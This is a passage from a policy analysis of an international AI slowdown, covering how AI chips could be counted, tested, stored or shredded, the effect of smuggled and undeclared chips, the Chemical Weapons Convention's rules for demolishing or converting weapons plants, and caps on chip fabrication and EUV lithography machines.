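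Researchers disagree about how hard it is to monitor how AI chips are used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they tried seriously. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility for confidential computations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside the staff, questioned them and examined the equipment could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. If so, destroying chips has less of an advantage while the agreement lasts, but it still has one afterwards because the destroyed chips remain unusable once the inspectors leave.

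Much of the online discussion of the proposal was about counting chips. Greenblatt thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5 percent, because he expected companies to keep normal records until fairly late. A critic replied that two published estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production differed by 50 percent, and doubted that intelligence agencies would soon do better than independent researchers. China and the United States might also reasonably distrust production records from each other's manufacturers.

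Another participant suggested START as a model. Someone objected that surplus warheads have no economic use apart from their uranium, while even very old AI chips have civilian uses. This makes chips much more expensive to give up than warheads, though it doesn't make START's procedures less useful.

### Plan A's cold storage

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, countries store chips for nearly the opposite purpose. They keep building data centers during the slowdown, and by 2040 the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing capacity, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. The American data centers are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival can destroy them if their owner cheats. Countries also keep chips in cold storage, beyond their rivals' reach. According to Forethought, these chips preserve the balance from before the deal: 80 percent American,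 8 percent Chinese and 12 percent for the rest of the world.

The stored chips are therefore insurance, mostly for the United States. If both countries lost their data centers, the American advantage over China would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1. Forethought points out that this would give China less reason to carry out the destruction after an American violation, which is when the plan depends on China doing so.

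The stored chips also keep the rebuild time short. Forethought estimates that total computing capacity under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. A store as large as the whole 2030 stock would then be about 1 percent of the 2033 total. After a mutual destruction, the stored chips would be nearly all that was left, and both countries could start reinstalling them the same day.

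### A destruction procedure for chips

The INF Treaty's procedure of declaring, inspecting and then destroying missiles would need some changes for chips.

Each government would first declare every AI chip under its control on a common date, listing each chip's model, serial number and location. A common date matters more than it did for missiles, because the world's computing capacity grows by about 25% every three months. The treaty would also have to specify whether a chip counts toward its owner's country or the country where it is located, since American cloud companies often build data centers abroad.

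The list must include chips that aren't running. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. The rest were presumably in transit or waiting for installation. Manufacturers also hold unsold chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes Huawei's stockpile of unfinished processors from TSMC, which a count of finished chips would miss.

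Inspectors would next check that the chips work. Otherwise an owner could hand over dead, fake or obsolete chips and keep the good ones. They would pick chips at random, run a standard calculation on each, and compare its speed and memory with the declared model. If an owner has swapped 1 percent of the chips in a batch, the chance that n random tests all miss the swap is

0.99^n

If an owner has swapped 1 percent of the chips for ones that don't work, inspectors who test about 300 chips at random have less than a 5 percent chance of missing the swap. They need nearly the same number of tests for a batch of ten thousand chips as for a million. To catch a swap of 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 tests. Some chips will have failed in normal use, so owners would have to list those separately beforehand.

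The inspectors would keep the tested batch in sight until it went into the shredder. Owners could first remove the drives that hold their data and model weights, just as the INF Treaty let the parties remove warheads before destroying their missiles. The memory next to the processor loses its contents without power, so inspectors would learn few secrets from handling the chips. The shredder would have to cut through both the processor and its memory so that nobody could salvage either.

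Destroying nine tenths of the chips in a year would be a large but manageable task. If the average chip counts as two H100-equivalents, a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents is 20 million chips. About 49,000 chips would have to be destroyed each day, compared with two and a half missiles a day under the INF Treaty. With 50 shredding sites, each would handle about 1,000 chips a day, or 125 servers with eight chips each, which a small team could monitor.

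Finally, the parties would compare the results with production records. The number of chips the fabs have made should equal the total of those shredded, those still declared, and documented failures. Any difference would mean either bad bookkeeping or uncounted stock. TSMC's records would cover most of the supply, but checking Huawei's domestic production would require Chinese records.

For example, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Megaspeed is under scrutiny over its ties to China, though nobody has proved where the roughly 50,000 missing processors went. Customs records can also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion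 of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

### Chips that nobody counted

Suppose a treaty requires a state to destroy 90 percent of its chips, but 5 percent of the stock is missing from the declaration. The state destroys 90 percent of the other 95 percent, which leaves 9.5 percent of the original stock. Together with the uncounted chips, 14.5 percent survives, nearly half as much again as the treaty intended. For an uncounted share u and a destroyed share d, the surviving share is

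u + (1 − u) × (1 − d)

| Uncounted share of the stock | Survives if 50% of the rest is destroyed | Survives if 90% is destroyed | Survives if 99% is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 10.9% | 2% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 20.8% |
| 35% | 67.5% | 41.5% | 35.7% |

Greenblatt claims that a 5 percent error would be good enough for a minimal deal. This is reasonable for modest cuts, since the error hardly matters if states destroy half their chips, but it is wrong for near-total ones. If states destroy 99 percent of their chips, a 5 percent error leaves six times as many as intended.

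Negotiators could try to correct for the missing chips. If they were sure that 5 percent of a state's chips were uncounted, they could require it to destroy 94.7 percent of its declared stock, which would leave it with the intended 10 percent of its total. But a state that had declared everything would keep only 5.3 percent, and it could not prove that it had declared everything.

Deep cuts also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.25 percent of a world stock of 40 million, but it would be 25 percent as large as the remaining declared stock if everyone else had destroyed 99 percent of their chips.

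### How far the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the American advantage over China range from about fivefold to tenfold. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. The national shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* imply a ratio of about seven to one. Plan A assumes ten to one at the time of the deal, some years from now.

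These figures don't all measure the same thing. Epoch's national shares describe where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by the owner's nationality and excludes smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the ownership data to estimate China's share at around 11 percent, measured in gigawatts of power. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because little about them is public.

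Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips that disappeared from legal supply chains and the other on sellers in China's gray market. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million.

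China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production, judging by Epoch's comparison of that figure with known smuggling cases. Its total stock at the end of 2025 was therefore between 1.5 and 2.8 million.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis had data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This is roughly one to two million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip models and on whether the gigawatts include cooling and other equipment. The total is above Epoch's median, but it probably also covers most of another year.

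Undeclared smuggled chips could have a large effect on a treaty. Suppose that Epoch's median estimate is right, and that China declared only its 1.2 million legal and domestic chips (in H100-equivalents) and destroyed 90 percent of them. It would have 120,000 left plus the 660,000 smuggled ones, or 42 percent of its actual stock. If the United States declared all of its roughly 14 million chips and destroyed 90 percent of them, its advantage would shrink from nearly eight to one to less than two to one. American negotiators would surely object to China's declaration, but the estimates are too wide for them to say how many chips were missing.

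David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants governments to get rid of both AI chips and the fabs that make them. In *Systematically dismantle the compute supply chain*, he proposes that governments buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at a large markup. This might work with private owners. Resellers of smuggled chips can get 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the government would have to offer more than that, and chips would become scarcer as more were shredded. A buyback would not persuade a government that was hiding chips.

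The size of the American stock is easier to establish because the US government could demand the sales records of Nvidia, Google and the cloud companies, while outsiders have to work from earnings reports and press coverage. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a few audits would cover most of it, though China would still have to believe the results.

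### What the chips are worth

Two of the smuggling cases give recent prices. Supermicro employees allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with the computing capacity of 141,000 H100s, or about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. The figure for the missing Megaspeed chips is about $15,000.

Construction costs give a similar result. A data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana cost about $35 billion and has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent for the whole site. Processors account for 39 percent of the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site, which also costs $35 billion, according to a Bernstein Research breakdown cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). At that share, the Indiana site's processors would have cost a little under $20,000 per H100-equivalent.

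At $15,000 to $20,000 each, 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $600 billion to $800 billion to replace. Epoch's figure of 20 million for the end of 2025 suggests a stock closer to 50 million, which could cost up to $1 trillion to replace. The Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments to spend almost that much on data centers worldwide in 2026.

Paying American owners the replacement cost of nine tenths of their chips would take roughly $400 billion to $650 billion, or between 1 and 2 percent of a year's GDP. Governments could pay less by basing compensation on the chips' age or likely resale value, which would fall because a ban on large training runs would reduce demand. But replacement cost leaves out the buildings, network and power equipment, which make up more than half the cost of a site and would lose much of their value without the chips.

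The owners would also lose the income from using the chips. According to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, and AI companies still couldn't get enough chips. Krueger argues that consumers would lose little besides AI itself, because phones and laptops have hardly improved lately. But Google and Meta also use AI chips for search, advertising and choosing what people see in their feeds.

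OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Destroying 90 percent of the total would have left 1.6 million for the whole world, less than half of what the three companies might have been using. Unless the treaty also decided who got the remaining chips, a cut deep enough to slow frontier developers would affect nearly everyone else first.

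While chips are in cold storage, their owner can no more use them than if they had been shredded. The only additional loss from shredding is the chance to use the chips later, which may not be worth much.

### How stored chips age

If the fabs keep running, a store of chips soon becomes a small part of the world's stock. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, all the chips that exist today would make up 16 percent of it after two years and about 1 percent after five. Stored chips would also be expensive to run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers has improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, after five years a stored chip would need more than four times as much electricity as a new one for the same calculation.

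Counting only operations may understate the gap. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The agent measure also reflects memory and communication between chips, where newer chips have apparently improved more.

Chip generations change quickly too. In January 2026, Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from its B300 chip and less than 10 percent from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 had been the most widely used AI chip two years earlier. An owner told to destroy half its chips would pick the oldest, so a treaty should set its quotas in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips.

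None of this applies if the fabs are closed and research on new chips has stopped. The stored chips would then remain among the best in the world however long the halt lasted. They might deteriorate physically, but experts disagree even about how long AI chips last in normal use, and nobody has kept them in sealed storage for decades. Inspectors could retest a sample every few years, but the owners would then also learn how many still worked.

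Once the fabs are closed, a store of aging chips would let its owners rebuild frontier AI sooner than if they had to make new ones. Closing the fabs also makes owners less willing to shred their chips, because they could not replace them.

### How much warning each option adds

The table shows the estimated rebuild time, in months, if a state decides to restart soon after the measure takes effect. The estimates assume that the data center halls are still standing and that installing chips takes five months. Like the earlier refill estimates, they also assume that the stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year and that closed fabs need 16 months to deliver their first chips. A "first cluster" has 100,000 H100-equivalents.

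| Option | First cluster, fabs open | First cluster, fabs closed | Old stock, fabs open | Old stock, fabs closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use, in place or at declared sites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold storage of all chips | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shredding 90%, with the rest in monitored use | 0 | 0 | 13 | 33 |
| Shredding all chips | 5 | 21 | 14 | 34 |

If fabs stay open, destroying every AI chip would delay the first cluster no longer than keeping the chips in storage would. The world's fabs produce about 100,000 H100-equivalents a day, so the state could replace the chips it needed quickly and would spend nearly all of the five months it takes to build the cluster on installation.

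The delay would also differ between countries. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it lacks fast memory. Even if Nvidia had made all of the roughly 37 million H100-equivalents that fabs now produce in a year, Huawei's output would be under 1.5 million. If China could not import chips, it would need more than two years at that rate to replace nine tenths of its current stock, while the United States could buy replacements in about eight months. China would therefore have good reason to reject equal percentage cuts unless the fabs that supply the United States closed too.

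For cold storage, the warning time could be almost the full five months, since a broken seal is hard to miss. A government in a hurry might need much less than five months, since xAI built all of Colossus in four. Disabling the chips would add the time needed to repair them or defeat their locks, but nobody has tested how long that would take a determined state.

With the fabs closed and all chips shredded, a state would need twenty-one months to build its first cluster, so other states could take three months to notice a restart and still have eighteen months of warning. No other combination in the table delays the first cluster by more than half a year, but this one depends on a nearly perfect count of the chips. If the state has 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden in a warehouse, it needs only five months, and no broken seal would alert other states because the hidden chips were never sealed.

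## How chemical weapons factories were destroyed or converted

Shredding AI chips adds far more rebuild time if the factories that make them are closed too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires its members not only to close the plants that made their chemical weapons but to demolish them or, in exceptional cases, convert them to civilian use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

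By August 2025, 14 countries had declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. They had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23. This work was finished by the end of 2018, according to the United Nations. That was more than eleven years after the general deadline, partly because Iraq and Syria joined the convention late.

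### Where a weapons factory begins

Chemical weapons are made from ordinary industrial chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention had to define when a chemical plant counts as a weapons factory. In the OPCW's text of the Convention, a production facility is the equipment for the "final technological stage" of production and the building that houses it. At this stage the equipment contains a chemical from Schedule 1, a list of substances with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Equipment for filling munitions also counts.

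The definition covers anything designed, built or used for these purposes since January 1, 1946, even if it never ran. It leaves out plants that make only the common ingredients, facilities with a capacity below one tonne, and plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 percent of the output.

### From declaration to demolition

*Article V* of the Convention sets out the main duties. Part V of its Verification Annex, the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, explains how to carry them out. The timetable starts when the Convention takes effect for a state, and the version below applies to founding members with plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals.

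| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The state stops all production |
| By day 30 | It declares its plants |
| By day 90 | It closes and disables them |
| Days 90 to 120 | Inspectors make their first visit and attach temporary seals |
| By day 240 | Inspectors install the agreed seals and monitoring devices |
| 180 days before demolition of a plant | The state submits a detailed plan |
| 60 days before demolition | The state and the OPCW's Executive Council agree on the plan |
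| By the end of year 1 | Demolition begins |
| By the end of year 10 | Demolition ends, and the state certifies this within 30 days |

The declaration gives each plant's location down to the building number, the chemicals it made and its yearly capacity. It includes a diagram of the process and an inventory of the buildings, specialized equipment and any spare parts. The state must also report production equipment it has sent to or received from other countries since 1946.

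To close a plant, crews disconnect the process controls and cut utilities to the production equipment, including power, heating and cooling. They bolt solid plates, called blind flanges, over pipe openings so that nobody can add or remove chemicals. They also block road and rail access for heavy transport. The owner may make safety repairs but may not replace process equipment.

A determined owner could reverse most of the steps taken to close a factory with hand tools and a few electricians, so closure is like cold storage for chips in being easy to undo. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats closure as a temporary measure and relies on seals and up to four inspections a year, at 48 hours' notice, until the factory is demolished.

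The treaty divides the ten-year destruction period into three parts and measures progress by production capacity, not by the number of plants, so states cannot leave their most productive plants until last. Suppose a state can make 10,000 tonnes of nerve agent a year, and the agreed level of remaining capacity for the end of year eight is 2,000 tonnes. It must destroy 4,000 tonnes of capacity by the end of year five, another 4,000 by the end of year eight and the rest by the end of year ten. Whenever it destroys a production line, it must also destroy the declared plants that supplied the line or filled munitions with its output. A treaty on chip factories could likewise set quotas by the computing capacity the factories can produce each year.

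Inspectors watch the demolition and check off each item on the inventory. If the state and the Executive Council can't agree on how to verify the work, inspectors monitor it continuously. Once every item is destroyed, they remove their monitoring devices and end regular inspections of the site.

### Specialized and standard equipment

A nerve agent plant contains many things that any chemical company might own, such as fire pumps and telephones, so the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* separates specialized items from standard ones.

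| | Specialized | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Reactors and purification units for the agent, anything that has touched it, filling machines, special air filters, custom control panels, dedicated spare parts | Production equipment in general use in the chemical industry, fire-fighting gear, medical and communications equipment |
| Buildings | Those that house specialized equipment set up for production or filling, or that have features unlike those of a normal chemical plant | Those built to ordinary industry standards |
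| If the state destroys the plant | Everything goes | Everything goes |
| If the state converts the plant | The equipment goes, and the buildings lose their special features | The state may keep it |

So the distinction matters mostly for conversion, but also for factories that made only the non-chemical parts of munitions, such as empty shells. Their owners have to destroy the specially designed molds and dies but can use the buildings and ordinary machines for other work.

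The Convention's annex classifies parts made of high-nickel alloys as specialized equipment because nerve agent production corrodes ordinary steel, although civilian companies that handle corrosive chemicals buy similar parts. The drafters compared each reactor with equipment in plants that make neither weapons agents nor corrosive chemicals, which avoided arguments about the reactor's possible civilian uses. An owner therefore can't keep a reactor by showing that a pesticide company has a similar one.

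### The test for conversion

A state may ask to keep a plant for civilian use "in exceptional cases of compelling need". It must state what it will make there, which equipment it will destroy and how it will ensure the plant keeps no standby capacity to make weapons. The OPCW inspects the site within 90 days of the request. All the member states then decide, on the Executive Council's recommendation, and any member that objects can force up to 90 days of consultations.

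Under Article V, a converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other peaceful facility that doesn't use Schedule 1 chemicals. The rule sets no minimum rebuild time. If a state could turn an ordinary pesticide plant into a nerve agent plant in a year, a converted plant that also took a year would pass. A stricter test would achieve little, because a state that wanted to cheat would start from the pesticide plant instead. A stricter test would also achieve little for a chip factory converted to other products if comparable factories nearby could make AI chips.

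The Chemical Weapons Convention used restart time as the standard for one kind of plant. States could temporarily use a weapons factory to destroy chemical weapons if restarting production there would take at least as long as in a closed plant. Afterward, they had to demolish the factory like the others.

Converted plants also face restrictions that most of their competitors don't. They may not make, process or use any chemical on Schedule 1 or on Schedule 2, the list of weapons ingredients with limited commercial uses. They may not make other highly toxic chemicals unless the Executive Council finds that this poses no risk. For ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, inspectors may enter at any time, look at everything and take samples. The state must also report on the plant every year during this period. After that, the Council decides what monitoring should follow.

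India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, says seven converted plants are still being monitored. They probably include one in Iraq and two in Libya, which the OPCW lists as still subject to verification. The OPCW inspected the Libyan plants in November 2024 and planned to monitor them through data alone from 2025 to 2028.

### Why Russia wanted to convert its plants

Syria declared 27 of the 97 facilities and destroyed them all. Other states converted 23 of the remaining 70, or about a third, even though conversion was meant to be an exception. Most of the converted plants were in Russia, which had inherited the Soviet chemical weapons industry.

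Russia had pressed for a conversion clause during the negotiations, mainly for economic reasons. It was short of money in the 1990s, and some of its weapons workshops stood inside large civilian chemical works. The Khimprom works at Novocheboksarsk, for example, had made a nerve agent related to VX as well as civilian products. The Convention accepts economic arguments for conversion, and a state that wants to convert an idle plant has to explain its "economic needs" in the request.

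Conversion spared Russia from demolishing usable buildings and paying for new ones, and it could preserve some jobs. The savings are hard to estimate because they depend on what an old workshop in a struggling chemical works was worth. They were probably smaller than one might expect from the word "conversion", because Russia still had to destroy the reactors, filling machines and everything else that had touched the agent, which was presumably the most dangerous part of the work. The Convention also normally requires the owner to pay for inspections, which last at least ten years longer at a converted plant than at a demolished one.

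Other members accepted some extra risk in return, because a state that kept its buildings could refit them sooner than it could build new ones. But if new reactors take longer to obtain and install than a building takes to put up, keeping the old building hardly shortens the rebuild. In that case the conversion rules are sensible, since they destroy the items that take longest to replace and let the owner keep the rest. Inspectors also have far better access to a converted plant than to an empty lot where the state might build again.

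### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in the fall of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. More than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country for destruction, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that all of Syria's declared chemical weapons had been destroyed. It has also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities.

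Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. Under questioning, the government of Bashar al-Assad amended it 20 times. The OPCW raised 26 issues with the declaration and had resolved seven when Assad fell in December 2024. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice in March 2017, more than a year after the declared stock was gone. If so, the sarin must have come from a hidden stock or from new production.

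The new government gave inspectors wider access. Besides 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the program, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 sites and thought Syria perhaps should have declared at least four of them. Barrels buried at one site contained chemical warfare agents. At another, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

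The OPCW (2026) reported in March that it had begun a complete inventory of the sites, equipment and munitions of Syria's chemical weapons program. Its staff left the country that month because of threats, but returned in the spring. In May they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

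The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Its members had suspended them in 2021. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). By mid-October, it had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to Syria's state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). The agency also reported that on November 24 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

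None of these discoveries proves that Assad kept a whole factory off the list. But inspectors knew for a decade that the declaration was unreliable, and they found the bombs only after the government that had hidden them fell. The Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" in another member country, which only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can block, but no member has ever requested one.

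Near-total cuts in AI chips would depend on complete declarations too, though large fabs should be much harder to hide than bombs.

### The chemical industry and the chemists

The Convention leaves the civilian chemical industry in place. Its Schedule 3 lists weapons chemicals and ingredients that companies make in large commercial quantities. One of them, phosgene, killed many people in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The OPCW inspects civilian plants, and by August 2025 it had carried out 4,891 of these inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year worldwide.

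Chlorine is even more common and isn't on any of the three lists, but the Convention counts it as a chemical weapon when someone intends to use it to poison people. An OPCW mission identified 20 incidents of likely or confirmed chemical weapons use in Syria. Demolishing every nerve agent plant in the country could not have prevented the 14 that involved chlorine.

Article V of the Convention covers equipment and buildings but not knowledge, so it doesn't require states to destroy recipes or retrain chemists. Former members of Syria's program could still explain it to inspectors more than a decade after the country joined. Their memories and the surviving archives would help anyone who wanted to restart production, but they are also among the best evidence of what Assad hid. A treaty that required states to destroy such records would make old declarations harder to check.

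A state with a modern chemical industry could therefore rebuild with trained engineers and established suppliers, even if every former weapons plant had been demolished. It would still need new filling machines, protective equipment and production lines for the agent, and other states might notice the construction. These obstacles matter most to a military that wants hundreds of tonnes, since a laboratory can make enough for an assassination. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

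## Capping chip fabrication and controlling lithography machines

States could demolish their nerve agent plants and still have a chemical industry, because few ordinary products need a nerve agent reactor. AI chips are harder to separate from the rest of the economy because the fabs that make them also make processors for phones, laptops and servers, often on the same machines. Parties to an agreement could leave those fabs running and accept that they could soon make AI chips again, or close them and also lose the processors they make for other uses.

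### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs the chip, and a fab prints many copies of it on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it from a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines then etch material away or deposit new material, and the cycle starts again. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a wafer in TSMC's 3-nanometer process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV light. (Lower numbers mean newer processes that fit more circuitry on a chip. They no longer measure anything in particular.)

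ASML's machines make EUV light by hitting each falling droplet of tin three times with a laser. The German company Zeiss makes the optics that guide the light to the wafer. A machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

Meanwhile, memory companies stack 8 or 12 memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI estimates that the processor is about 16 weeks old when the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. The 16 weeks fit the four months the earlier estimates allowed for making the first chips in a reopened fab.

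### Where the supply chain is narrowest

Very few companies can do each of these steps. The table combines figures from ASML, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis.

| Stage | Main producers | Scale | Share used for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 250 to 300 installed by March 2026, about 65 more planned for the year | No good estimate |
| 3-nanometer wafers | TSMC | Fully booked | Just under 60% in 2026 |
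| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion market in 2025 | More than 90% in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | More than 90% in 2025 |

The shares for memory and packaging cover only the four largest American chip designers, so the true figures are somewhat higher. The same four companies used only about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025. Since then, most new AI chips have moved to the 3-nanometer process, where they compete with phone chips for capacity. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect AI to take 86 percent of 3-nanometer wafers in 2027.

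The main bottleneck in AI chip production moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging capacity roughly doubled in each of those years, and TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* forecasts that it will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Other companies, including Amkor and Intel, can also do some of this work. Packaging is therefore probably the easiest of the four stages to rebuild.

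EUV machines are the hardest to replace, and even a few can supply a lot of computing power. Patel calculates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips takes about 2 million EUV exposures, including those for memory. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so three and a half machines can supply a gigawatt of chips each year. A gigawatt can power seven clusters of 100,000 H100s, so one machine can supply the equivalent of at least two such clusters a year, and more in practice because newer chips do more computation per watt.

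If states destroyed 99 percent of 300 machines, the remaining three could still supply chips for six large clusters a year, provided they were in a working fab.

### Tracking every new chip

The mildest proposal is Article VI of the MIRI draft, which lets AI chip production continue under monitoring. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through packaging, sale and installation at a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If an owner closed a factory or converted it to other products, inspectors would oversee the closure or conversion and then stop monitoring the site.

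The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that AI chips last only a few years, while a fab can keep making them for many more. They worry that a state might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. The difference is large because an EUV machine that runs for ten years can supply nearly three gigawatts of chips.

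Under Article VI, China could veto every new lithography machine for TSMC, and the United States could veto every one for Chinese fabs. If the two governments distrusted each other enough to use these vetoes, the rule would in effect freeze new fabs.

Monitoring alone does not lengthen the rebuild time, because a state that left the agreement would still have running fabs and a delivery of new chips every week.

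### A ceiling on chips or memory

Article VI also allows the Council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth, while preventing anyone from building up spare capacity for a quick breakout.

Even a production cap that only allowed worn-out chips to be replaced would be high. If a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents wears out over five years, replacing it takes 8 million a year, a little over a fifth of current output. That is enough to build a new cluster of 100,000 every four or five days. If states had first destroyed nine tenths of the stock, replacement would take 800,000 a year, enough for one such cluster every six or seven weeks.

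A ceiling on the output of AI processors would also leave the fabs largely intact. If they used their free capacity for phone processors, a state that left the agreement could return to its old output of AI processors after one production cycle of about four months. To lengthen that delay, the ceiling would have to apply to capacity, and owners would have to scrap the machines they no longer needed.

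A limit on HBM would be easier to target. Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, so cutting it would hardly affect phones. Phones might even get cheaper, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and AI demand has driven up memory prices. Designers could switch to slower memory, but their chips would spend more time waiting for data.

The limit would have to cover stockpiled memory too. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American export controls closed that market. An H100 uses five stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for 1.4 million H100s. Buyers would probably also stockpile memory during treaty negotiations.

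Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips, in case nobody can monitor production or stop smuggling. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that none were making AI chips.

### A halt to new EUV machines

States could instead stop ASML from delivering more EUV machines. ASML sold 48 in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments*. ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and is studying another 30 percent increase in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. Patel had expected ASML to reach that level only around 2030.

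A halt to new lithography machines would mostly limit future chip production. Patel forecasts 700 installed machines by the end of the decade, and stopping now would leave about half as many. But the 250 to 300 machines already installed in March could supply 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. That is more than the 52 gigawatts a year that Patel says OpenAI's Sam Altman wants by 2030. A state rebuilding frontier AI after a halt would therefore not have to wait for new machines.

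The halt would also favor the United States and its allies over China. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block EUV sales to China, so the existing machines are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other countries friendly to the United States. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The halt would come close to doing that, unless China could count on its rivals to give up some of the machines they already have.

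### Why conversion hardly works for fabs

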